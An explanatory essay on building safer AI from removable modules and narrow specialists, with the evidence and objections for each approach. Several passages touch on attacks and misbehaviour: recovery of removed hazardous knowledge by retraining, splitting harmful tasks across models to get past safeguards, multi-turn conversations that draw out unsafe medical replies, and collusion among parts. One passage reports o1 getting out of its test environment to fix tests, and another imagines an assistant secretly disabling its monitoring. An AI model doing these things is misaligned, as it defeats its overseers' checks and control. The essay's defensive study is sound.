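They tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on general text, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, but it needed about 6% more computation to reach that loss. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the lost performance, the same number as for a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. After RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's activity on hazardous text, an attacker needed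 13 million.

### How GRAM trains its modules

The method that Roland and colleagues developed, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), extends this to several sensitive subjects at once. Each feed-forward block has a large core and one small module per subject. The block's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, these settings depend on the label of each batch.

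- On a virology batch, the core and the virology module are on. The module always learns from the batch. The core learns from it with a probability that the developers choose, which was one half in the main experiment.
- On a core batch, such as ordinary web text, the core always learns. With a probability of one fifth in the main experiment, the program also turns on a random module, which then learns too.

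The core therefore learns from half of the virology batches, but always with the virology module on and contributing to the output. Turning on random modules in core batches makes the core perform about equally well with modules on or off. In a smaller test, a core trained without modules did worse when one was on, and a core always trained with one on did badly without it.

After training, a company can turn each module on, off, or partly on for a given user. Increasing the virology module's weight from 0 to 1 gradually restored the model's performance on virology without changing its performance on core text.

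### Measuring what the model has lost

Loss figures for different subjects are hard to compare, so Roland and colleagues convert them into computation. They record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, falls during training. The compute ratio of another model on a given subject is

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needed to reach the other model's loss) / (steps it needed to reach its own final loss)

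Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If a model with its virology module turned off has the same virology loss as the ordinary model had at step 6,000, its compute ratio is 0.6. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for subjects the user should have access to, and a low ratio for the rest.

A ratio of 0.6 can correspond to only a small increase in loss, because loss falls slowly late in training. For example, if loss falls as the −0.1 power of the number of steps, a model with a ratio of 0.6 has a loss only 5% higher than the ordinary model's. The ratio doesn't show which tasks the model can no longer do.

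### Tests on four sensitive subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code and scientific papers. The four modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, so together they made up 1% of the data. The core data included general scientific papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so a model without virology couldn't do badly on the subject merely because it had never seen a scientific paper.

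Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained on filtered data, one on the core alone and four on the core plus one subject each. GRAM nearly matched all five with a single training run, so it needed a fifth of the computation. The saving grows with the number of combinations a company wants to offer. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and GRAM maintained its performance on the subjects it kept when all four were on, even though it had never trained that way.

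A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when every document had a label. It trains a model on core data only, freezes it, and trains a small adapter for each subject. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once.

An earlier test on children's stories gives the most complete figures. It used 26-million-parameter models, with story topics in place of dangerous subjects. The attack in the last column was brief retraining on the removed topics.

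| Method | Core topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

*Compute ratios. Lower is better in the last two columns.*

GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did, while the attack almost completely undid unlearning. The 800-million-parameter models showed the same pattern, but the attacker there had only half a million tokens per subject, compared with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. A more determined attacker would probably recover more.

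The labels in the main experiment came from each document's source, so an educational web page about viruses presumably counted as core text. Turning off the virology module removes what the model learned mainly from specialist papers but may leave school-level virology in place. This could suit a coding assistant, which needs basic knowledge of what a viral genome is.

### Larger models lose more

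Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. Filtering had a larger effect on the removed subjects as models grew, while performance on core text and on virology, the subject they kept, stayed close to the ordinary model's. GRAM followed the same trend.

They suggest that a small model improves at virology mostly by learning how English works, which it can learn from any text. A large model already knows that, so more of its improvement has to come from facts about viruses, many of which a filtered model never sees. If this is right, tests on small models underestimate how much a large model would lose from filtering.

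The larger models also resisted retraining better, partly because the attacker's data stayed at half a million tokens per subject while the training data grew about a hundredfold. The two largest sizes had only one run per method, and at 5 billion parameters the researchers changed how they combined GRAM's gradients, which made the model better at virology than expected from the trend. A model with 5 billion parameters is still small by commercial standards.

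### Why missing labels matter less

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. Filtering has to treat unlabelled documents as ordinary text, so the model learns virology from them. GRAM turns on every module for these documents and trains the whole network on them. In 400-million-parameter models with all the modules turned off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Its ratio on core text was 0.96, slightly lower than filtering's 0.99.

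Letting every part of the model learn from an unlabelled virology paper helps keep virology out of the core, probably because the virology module has already learned from labelled papers and can predict much of the text. This leaves less error for the core to correct.

As a simplified example, suppose that predicting virology well requires the core and the module to contribute a total of 1, and that each training step moves the parts it trains by the same small fraction of the remaining error. Steps on labelled papers train only the module, while steps on unlabelled papers train both. If the two kinds of step are equally common, the module moves twice as far as the core, so the core ends up contributing one third of the total. With filtering, the core learns from the unlabelled papers alone and ends up contributing the whole total. Under GRAM's rule, in which half of the labelled batches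 also train the core, the core contributes 43%.

Real modules may do better than this, because neurons that already respond to virology tend to receive larger updates from new virology papers. Shilov and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with part of each model reserved for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved part, while English stories mainly updated the rest. Less Spanish leaked out of the reserved part as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues offer absorption as a hypothesis for their own result but have not tested it directly.

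### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Gradient masking and GRAM must be applied from the start of training, so they can't help a developer who already has a trained model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move hazardous knowledge into new experts added to a trained mixture-of-experts model. Their method, REX, has four steps.

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. Add copies of them as new, removable experts, and weaken the originals.
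2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts. General text runs without the new experts and changes only the old ones. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and general tokens elsewhere.
3. Remove the new experts, and use light unlearning to clean up what is left in the rest of the model.
4. Put the new experts back, carry out the usual fine-tuning, and remove them again before releasing the model to the public.

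Authorised users can have the version that still contains the new experts. The results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B before any fine-tuning show how much each step contributes.

| Version | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts attached, rest cleaned up | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| New experts removed, rest cleaned up | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts removed, no clean-up | 62.9% | 78.6% |
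| Clean-up of the original model only | 41.6% | 81.8% |

Removing the new experts lowers the hazardous-biology score by 48.4 points, to within 8 points of guessing. It lowers the general-knowledge score by 2.9 points, leaving it 5.2 points below the original model's. The clean-up is essential, because without it the model still scores 62.9% on hazardous biology. REX seems to work partly by copying hazardous knowledge into the new experts and then unlearning the old copy, rather than by moving it.

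REX's advantage over unlearning is clearer after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences. With the best of nine unlearning methods, the score on hazardous biology rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, nearly the original score. With REX, it rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. As with absorption, most of what the model relearned about biology went into the new experts, which the developers then removed.

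That result applies to fine-tuning by the developers, who have the new experts. When the model was trained without them, as anyone who downloads the public version would have to do, the score rose to 63.0%. This is still lower than the 78.8% that the model reached after clean-up alone, but it is a large recovery from training that wasn't about biology, and an attacker would choose more relevant text.

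The results also vary between models and subjects. Another model, Intern-S2, scored 55.0% on hazardous biology after fine-tuning with the new experts attached. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, though later fine-tuning recovered most of the loss.

### Letting subjects emerge from documents

*EMO*, by Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model whose experts form groups without developers having to label any subjects. The method relies on each document usually being about one subject. For each training document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and picks a pool of experts with the highest averages. It then selects each token's experts from that pool.

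A standard load-balancing penalty would undermine this by spreading each document across many experts, so the researchers balanced expert use over large groups of documents instead. They also varied the pool size randomly from 8 to 127, the total number of experts the router can choose from, because a model trained with one pool size worked poorly at others.

The resulting groups match recognisable subjects, such as health or US politics. In a standard mixture trained on the same trillion tokens, the groups matched kinds of word, such as prepositions and definite articles. When the researchers kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to each subject, EMO's scores on general-knowledge tests fell by about 1 point, compared with 10 for the standard mixture. With an eighth of the experts, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard mixture about 15.

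With all its experts, EMO did about as well as the standard mixture on one general-knowledge test (42.8% compared with 42.4%) and slightly worse on school mathematics (12.0% compared with 13.9%). Small groups of experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch on a miscellaneous category of questions, as one would expect if the groups are specialised.

These tests show that a group of experts is enough for its own subject, but a safety argument also depends on what else the group can do. A coding assistant made from a quarter of EMO's experts might still answer virology questions. Nothing in the training keeps virology out of the other experts, since about half of all documents have a pool of more than half the experts, and one further expert processes every token. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off risky subjects as future work. They would need to test the remaining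 experts on those subjects, and then try to retrain them.

### Experts trained on private data

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is how organisations can improve a shared model without handing over their data. It starts with a public 7-billion-parameter model. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward blocks to make a new expert and trains the copy on private data alongside the frozen public version. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the experts can also work together when combined. Each owner also trains the row of the router's matrix that selects its expert, so combining the experts requires no joint training.

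A data owner who later withdraws can have the expert trained on their data deleted, along with its router row. No other part of the model has trained on that data, so this gives a stronger guarantee than GRAM, whose core learns from some of the sensitive text. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

A version of FlexOlmo with experts for mathematics, code and educational text scored 47.8 on average across 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model. An ordinary mixture of experts with access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same training computation and 51.5 with twice as much, which was enough to train on the full dataset. Keeping the data separate therefore lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with the best joint model. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run. Its largest version, with eight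 experts, uses 20 billion parameters for each token, nearly three times as many as the public model.

The guarantee covers only the expert's training data, so withdrawing an expert may not remove its subject from the model. If a virology institute withdrew its expert, the model would retain any virology the public model had learned from the web. Developers who wanted to remove the subject would have to filter the public data as well. Sharing an expert can also reveal a little of its training data. With the mathematics expert included, the researchers could extract 0.7% of a sample of the expert's training documents, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on them.

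### What each design costs

| Design | When developers apply it | What removal achieved | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | Training from scratch | Biology as slow to relearn as after strict filtering | 6% more computation for the same general loss |
| GRAM | Training from scratch | Close to separately filtered models | Slightly worse on core text, and about a quarter more parameters to store at 800 million |
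| REX | After pretraining | Hazardous biology down from 80.8% to 32.4% | 5.2 points of general knowledge compared with the original Qwen3.5 |
| EMO | Training from scratch | Not tested | Up to 1.9 points with all experts, and about 1 more with a quarter of them |
| FlexOlmo | Extending a public model | All the owner's data removed | 3.7 points compared with joint training on all the data, and more computation per token |

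These drawbacks are mostly small, which is encouraging for premise 5, but Roland and colleagues measured them on models far behind the leading ones. They also have not tested whether GRAM's separation survives the instruction training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### The core is still a generalist

Removing a module does little to reduce interference in the rest of the network. In the earlier worked example, with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, removing a module that held 10,000 of the features would leave the noise from the others practically unchanged, so a probe for malware would have much the same false alarms as before. While a module is on, it also adds its output to the activity it shares with the core, where its features can overlap with all the others.

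Removable modules make some of the precision in premise 3 unnecessary. The safety benefit comes from the model lacking an ability, such as virology, and developers can remove that ability by deleting the whole module. They don't have to find the virology features or edit them without affecting neighbouring features. They do need to label documents, but not all of them.

Whether the ability is missing depends on who has the module. A company that deletes the module before releasing a model has removed the ability from what people download. But if it keeps the module on its servers and turns it off for most customers, it has only restricted their permissions. A thief who copied the full model, or a customer who exploited a fault in the access system, would have the ability at full strength.

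### Abilities that overlap

A module can hold only the part of a subject that the core doesn't need. Roland and colleagues measured this limit on the children's stories by varying how often the core could train on text about the removable topics.

| Chance that removable topics train the core | Core topics | Kept topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

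*Compute ratios. Lower is better in the last column.*

The core improves when it learns from the removable topics, but it then keeps more knowledge of those topics after the modules are removed. Developers can choose a compromise, but no setting gave both the best core and the most complete removal.

REX shows a similar conflict in real subjects. On the general-knowledge test's biology and health questions, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after removal of the new experts and clean-up of the rest, compared with 85.8% after clean-up alone. On all other subjects, the two versions were one point apart. So the method removed a good deal of ordinary biology knowledge along with the hazardous part.

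Malware and penetration testing are a harder case for a coding assistant, because a module can't separate two uses of the same knowledge. If both are in a cybersecurity module, a customer who needs to test a network's defences also gets the ability to attack one. If the developers put penetration testing in the core instead, much of the knowledge needed for malware goes with it. Developers can still usefully give the whole subject to trusted customers and withhold it from others.

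### Choosing the subjects in advance

GRAM and REX need someone to list the dangerous subjects and collect examples of them. In Casper's terms, this makes them a blacklist approach, which doesn't protect against dangers nobody foresaw. Absorption helps when some virology papers have no label, but it can't be expected to help if nobody thought to create a virology module.

On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 without making the core worse, although removal became slightly less effective because each topic had less data. But adding a subject to GRAM after training means training again, and REX needs a further round of training on examples of the new hazard.

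EMO doesn't need a list of dangerous subjects during training, but developers still have to decide which subjects are dangerous and find the expert modules that handle them. FlexOlmo divides knowledge by who owns the data, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. In every case, the core or public model learns from broad text that nobody has sorted by risk. Like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, it may also be able to use a virology paper that someone pastes into the prompt.

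## Narrow models joined by a coordinator and tools

Removable modules still leave a generalist at the core of the network. Developers can instead build a system from separate networks, each with its own job, and have a coordinating model divide the work among them. Under premise 5, the system as a whole then has to do a generalist's work at acceptable cost.

### One task from request to result

Suppose a programmer at a hospital laboratory asks for software that warns doctors when a patient's viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is rising. The coordinator uses a biology model to determine how large a rise has to be before it matters, then passes the answer to a coding model, which writes the program. Ordinary software tests the program, and a person approves it before installation.

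| Part | What it must know | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | What the laboratory wants and which part can supply it | Send messages to the other parts |
| Biology model | How viral load varies | Answer questions in text |
| Coding model | Programming and the format of the records | Edit files in one folder |
| Test runner (ordinary software) | Nothing beyond its instructions | Run the program on made-up records, without internet access |
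| Installer (ordinary software) | Nothing beyond its instructions | Install programs that a named person has approved |

The system can fail even if every part works properly. For HIV, doctors usually treat a threefold change in viral load as the smallest that clearly exceeds normal variation. For hepatitis B, the usual warning sign during treatment is a tenfold rise. If the coordinator's prompt omits that the laboratory tests for hepatitis B, the biology model may give the threefold figure for HIV. The coding model then uses that figure, and the software tests pass because they check for a threefold rise.

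### What separation provides

Features in separate networks can't interfere with each other, and retraining a biology model leaves every weight in a separate coding model unchanged. But separate models aren't necessarily narrow. If developers fine-tune both from the same generalist, each still represents both subjects.

Developers can also read the messages between parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggests monitoring which services a system calls. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help making nerve poisons should trigger a warning. This monitoring doesn't depend on premise 3, because it needs no access to any model's internal activity.

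A readable message may still omit what determined the answer. For example, "Use a threefold threshold" doesn't show that the biology model assumed HIV. Messages may also stop being readable. In his 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler predicts that models will exchange lists of numbers that represent concepts directly, instead of text. He also counts explicit interfaces and comprehensible parts among the safety advantages of such systems. These positions are hard to reconcile because a monitor would have to decode the numbers, which would bring back the problems of reading internal activity.

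Separate permissions are a more dependable benefit. The coding model in the hospital example can't leak patient records because it receives only made-up ones. As Drexler points out, a part can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. This is true even if nobody understands how the part works.

Finally, developers can replace one part without retraining the others, although they must still retest the whole system. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes running the old and new versions on the same requests and counting how often the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to asking a person. This count would miss a change within an answer, such as a new biology model answering "tenfold" where the old one answered "threefold", so the paper recommends scoring the answers as well.

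### What the coordinator has to know

A coordinator needs some knowledge of every subject it delegates, but perhaps less than one might expect. Rathi and Radford's filtered models knew little medicine but could still recognise medical questions, so a coordinator without virology could probably send a question about viral load to the right specialist. It would need to know more to realise that the answer depends on which virus is involved, and it might leave that detail out. Developers could partly make up for this by training the biology model to ask for missing details.

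Drexler suggests in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that developers could filter the coordinator's training data and give it selective access to outside sources. The argument that a model is safer because it lacks a dangerous ability would also apply to the coordinator. However, filtered models can still use facts in their prompts, and the coordinator's prompt includes the specialists' answers. A coordinator trained without virology could therefore collect it from a biology model one question at a time. Safety would then depend on permissions that control what the biology model answers and for whom.

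### How errors compound

If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, a ten-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a fifty-step task 36% of the time. For a ten-step task to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

A single generalist that works through ten steps has the same problem, but a divided system can also lose something whenever one part hands work to another. If each step includes a handover that fails 1% of the time, the success rate falls from 82% to 74%.

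Checking can recover much of this loss. If a checker catches nine out of ten errors and the system corrects them, each step's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and all ten steps succeed 98% of the time. But the calculation assumes the checker's mistakes are independent of the worker's. In the hospital example, the tests used the same wrong threshold as the program, so they could not catch the error.

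### Drexler's proposal

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report Drexler wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenges the assumption that very capable AI would have to be a single agent with goals of its own. Drexler thinks a large collection of AI services could do the same work, including developing new services. In Rohin Shah's summary of the report, a service delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

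Drexler's services do narrow jobs but may have broad knowledge. A translation system might translate better if it knew history, chemistry and engineering, but its job would still end once it had produced the translated text. The proposal therefore doesn't rely on reducing interference or removing dangerous abilities. Drexler expects safety to come partly from the limits on each job and partly from competition, because training a system to do one job quickly and cheaply discourages work that doesn't contribute to that job. That pressure is weaker when a company serves the same general model to customers with thousands of different jobs, because those customers need different abilities.

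Drexler argues that dividing the work need not reduce capability much, because many areas of knowledge depend little on one another. A chemical company needs both organic chemistry and customer relations, but the manager who coordinates them needs to know only a small part of each. A coordinator could represent tasks and services as points in a shared space and choose the service nearest to each task. If no service was close enough, it could call on another service to build one.

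The report also cites as evidence a 2017 translation model whose thousands of experts came to handle different parts of the work during training. This evidence looks weaker now that researchers have found that later language models use the same experts for unrelated topics.

Drexler lists several safety advantages, including testing parts separately, comparing independent proposals, and having some systems look for faults in others' work. Drexler concedes that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. The same services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and Drexler thinks someone probably will build artificial general intelligence unless others prevent it.

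### The economics of many small models

The essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* also argues for small models on the basis of the computation needed to train and run them. Training computation is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens. Developers usually increase the two together, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation to train. The computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 10,000 models with 5 billion each. Together, these would have a hundred times as many parameters as the large model, and each would take far less computation to run.

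The comparison leaves out the supply of text. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is 10 trillion tokens for the large model and 100 billion for each small one. The 10,000 small models together would need 1,000 trillion. Few specialities have close to 100 billion tokens of their own, and Roland and colleagues had about 40 million for each of their sensitive subjects. The specialists would have to train mostly on the same general text, and much of their combined capacity would therefore store copies of the same basic skills.

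Drexler acknowledges other difficulties, such as finding experts to choose the data and check the results, and expects AI assistance to reduce them. Large models would remain as coordinators, with generality as their speciality. One of the essay's examples is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a general-purpose large language model decides how to use a set of mostly narrow components: 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

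Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that the 2019 report missed the importance of general models that companies can adapt cheaply to many jobs. In Barnett's illustration, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation another $1 billion. Automating ten tasks then costs $10 trillion with separate models and about $1.01 trillion with adapted ones. Barnett still expects specialists to exist, because smaller models are cheaper to run once adapted. But most would be adapted from a few base models and could share the same faults.

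### Can separate parts compete with a unified model?

Richard Ngo sums up the main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) as a dilemma. Individual services are harder to make safe the more powerful they are, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One difficulty is that some tasks don't divide well. To write comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it along the way and draw on wide background knowledge. It is unclear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Ngo accepts that advanced AI might have modules, but expects that modules whose jobs and interfaces people can understand will perform worse than modules a network learns freely.

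Ngo also argues that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, it is more efficient to combine the services. Multilingual experiments by Longpre and colleagues support this for languages, which seem to share most of their circuits. Drexler's example of organic chemistry and customer relations is about separate bodies of facts, whereas Ngo's argument is about shared skills. Both could be right if specialists hold different facts but each needs its own copy of the skills.

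The coordinator is the more serious safety problem. To combine specialists for unfamiliar tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out plans over long periods. If it also had goals of its own, it could use the specialists to pursue them. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the coordinator could itself consist of limited services. The disagreement would then be about whether coordination can be divided without losing too much performance. It probably can in the hospital example, because each request has a clear end. Running the hospital for a year would be much harder to divide.

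Despite these objections, Ngo thinks a superintelligent system made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent of similar ability. The main doubt is whether companies would keep using services once agents became available.

### Why tools become agents

A tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect that tool AIs will not remain tools.

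The economic reason is that people slow a system down. Suppose the AI models in the hospital system take ten minutes to write a program and a person takes ten minutes to check it. If the models become ten times as fast, the job takes eleven minutes, and the person accounts for 91% of the time. Making the models even faster can save at most one more minute, so the incentive to remove the person grows as the models improve. People may also lose the skill to check the work. Branwen gives the example of chess, where human partners eventually caused more mistakes than they prevented.

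The other reason is that being able to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which tools to use. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to give information. The proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

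This argument uses a very broad definition of action that includes a network's choice of which words in its input to process most. Such choices can improve a coding model without giving it any reason to acquire money or resist being switched off. The essay makes a good case that useful systems will make more choices for themselves, but a system that chooses its own search terms can still have a short task, a limited budget and no access to patient records.

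Branwen's economic prediction has held up well. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that companies are deliberately making their models more agentic because customers want it. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Developers who want specialists to remain tools will probably have to restrict their permissions, because training and demand both favor more agentic models.

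### Abilities that appear in combination

A system can have dangerous abilities that none of its parts has. Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs knowledge, the ability to act and a goal. Developers might withhold at least one of these from every part of a system, but the whole could still have all three if the specialists have the knowledge, the tools can act and the coordinator's instructions contain a goal. Drexler similarly warns in his essay that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own.

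In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may first appear in groups of limited agents with complementary skills, which they call "patchwork AGI". Testing the safety of each agent separately could then miss what the group can do. They propose controlled markets in which agents trade services, with transaction records, reputation systems and human oversight. They don't claim to have observed patchwork AGI.

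In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in experiments that people could divide a harmful task between models and succeed more often than with any one of them alone. A capable model with safeguards can do difficult parts that look harmless, while a weaker model without safeguards does the rest.

A coordinator's normal work includes dividing tasks in much the same way. The coding model in the hospital system receives a request to compare two numbers, with no information about what they are for. Limiting each part's information protects patients' privacy, but it also prevents the parts from detecting a harmful purpose. Somebody has to monitor the whole request as well as the individual messages.

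The parts might also work together against their operators, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Drexler thinks collusion is easy to disrupt if operators use diverse systems that check one another. Barnett's point about shared base models weakens this defence. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of dangerous plans would together miss 1%, but two checkers with identical blind spots would still miss 10%. Developers therefore need checkers with different origins, and assigning different roles to copies of one model doesn't provide that.

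### What the comparisons have measured

Much of the evidence on performance comes from companies that sell chips or models. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues, including researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, trained a coordinator with 8 billion parameters that could search the web, run code, and call specialised and general models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the system scored 37.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 35.1%, and the system was about 2.5 times as efficient. It also outperformed GPT-5 on two other benchmarks at about 30% of the cost.

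GPT-5 was also one of the models the coordinator could call, so the experiment shows that a small model can save money by deciding when a large one is necessary, not that a team of narrow models can replace the large one. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers mostly at Nvidia, estimates that small models could take over between 40% and 70% of the calls to large models in three agent systems. Nvidia benefits commercially from wider use of AI agents.

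Anthropic reported a larger gain in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A Claude Opus 4 model directing several Claude Sonnet 4 models outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's own research test. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. Anthropic charges customers by the token, so it has a financial interest in the use of these systems. All the models were generalists with narrow instructions, so the improvement came from dividing the work rather than from specialist knowledge.

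Dividing the work can also make performance much worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. A central coordinator improved results by about 81% in financial analysis, where agents could work on different parts at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. This supports Ngo's view that some tasks don't divide well. Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good at the task, so better general models may reduce the advantage of coordination.

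These experiments measured performance and cost. They didn't test whether a divided system is harder to misuse or easier to control, which the safety argument depends on. They do suggest, regarding premise 5, that coordination is affordable for tasks with separable parts, usually in systems that include a generalist.

### Trusting a small model within limits

Developers can also limit a small model to requests they have reason to trust it with. Abbas and colleagues call this bounded specialisation. The developers define which requests the small model handles reliably, watch for any others, and pass those on to a broader model or a person.

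How well this works depends on how accurately the system recognises which requests a narrow model can handle. Suppose a small coding model costs 1 cent per request and a large one costs 10 cents. The large model makes errors on 2% of all requests. The small one does equally well on the 90% of requests within its specialty, but makes errors on 30% of the rest.

| Policy | Average cost per request | Errors |
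|---|---|---|
| Always use the small model | 1.0 cents | 4.8% |
| Pass on half of the outside requests | 1.45 cents | 3.4% |
| Pass on all of the outside requests | 1.9 cents | 2.0% |
| Always use the large model | 10 cents | 2.0% |

*Assumes that recognising the boundary costs nothing and that the system passes on no inside requests.*

With perfect recognition of the cases that need passing on, the combined system is as accurate as the large model at about a fifth of the cost. But specialists can be brittle just outside their area, and language models can be confident when they are wrong, so the cases that most need passing on may be the hardest to recognise.

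Average error rates can also hide the errors that matter. Abbas and colleagues describe an assistant that is asked to rewrite a meeting note, answer a question about a supplier's current return policy, and act on a customer's account. Rewriting the note needs only a cheap model, the policy question needs up-to-date evidence, and the account action may need a separate check of the customer's authority or a person's approval. The system should therefore account for how harmful an error would be as well as how likely it is. For instance, it might let a model draft a message about a refund but not issue the refund.

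They express the cost of a request as

expected cost = first answer + q_r × retry + q_h × human review + the sum of p_k × L_k

where q_r and q_h are the probabilities of needing a retry or a review, p_k is the probability of failure type k, and L_k is the damage it does. Developers choose the system with the greatest value after subtracting these costs. Severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error, stay out of the sum. Each has a maximum acceptable probability, and no saving can justify exceeding it. The framework is conceptual, and Abbas and colleagues ran no experiments with it.

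Where the system sends difficult requests also matters for safety. If a coding specialist that lacks virology knowledge passes every unfamiliar question to a generalist, a user can still get virology answers from the system by asking. The specialist's narrowness then saves money but doesn't prevent misuse. To keep the safety benefit, the developers would have to send such requests to a person, refuse them, or give the generalist the same restrictions.

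## Do narrow systems do less harm?

According to premise 4, more accurate edits, monitors and steering lead to less harm. The argument from absent ability doesn't need this premise, because a model can't do damage with an ability it lacks, however little anyone understands about the rest of it. Under both arguments, whether narrow systems do less harm depends on the kind of harm.

Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, as when a coding assistant secretly disables its own monitoring. Misuse means that a person uses the system to hurt others, as when a criminal has a coding assistant write malware. Plain error means that the system attempts its job and gets it wrong, as when a coding assistant leaves a security hole in a hospital's website.

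### Specialists made from generalists

Many specialist models are generalists fine-tuned on one subject. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well 22 language models, six of them medical, resist misuse. They took 67 ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, wrote requests that violate them, and worked each request into a three-turn conversation in Japanese that begins innocently. Two other language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

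Two of the medical models, both called II-Medical, came from general Qwen3 models that were also in the test, so each can be compared with the model it came from.

| Parameters | General model (Qwen3) | Medical version (II-Medical) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

*Average safety score. Higher is safer.*

Each model faced 2,345 conversations, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but both pairs come from a single developer. The result may also have little to do with medicine. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened models' refusals. A specialist in law or programming could lose safety in the same way, and so could a generalist after careless fine-tuning.

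Liu and colleagues repeated the test in English on the six medical models. A conversation passed if all three replies scored above 2. The models' pass rates were 8–16% in English and 14–36% in Japanese, so poor Japanese does not explain the low scores. But the team tested no general models in English, so the two II-Medical pairs remain the best evidence that specialisation lowered the scores.

The medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B refused 99% of the unsafe medical questions that Gan and colleagues asked it, while an earlier MedGemma of the same size passed only 26% of the Japanese conversations. The versions, languages and scoring differ, but the form of the test probably explains part of the gap, because a model can refuse a blunt question more easily than one that a conversation leads up to. A hospital that tested its specialist model only with blunt questions could badly overestimate how well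 the model resists misuse.

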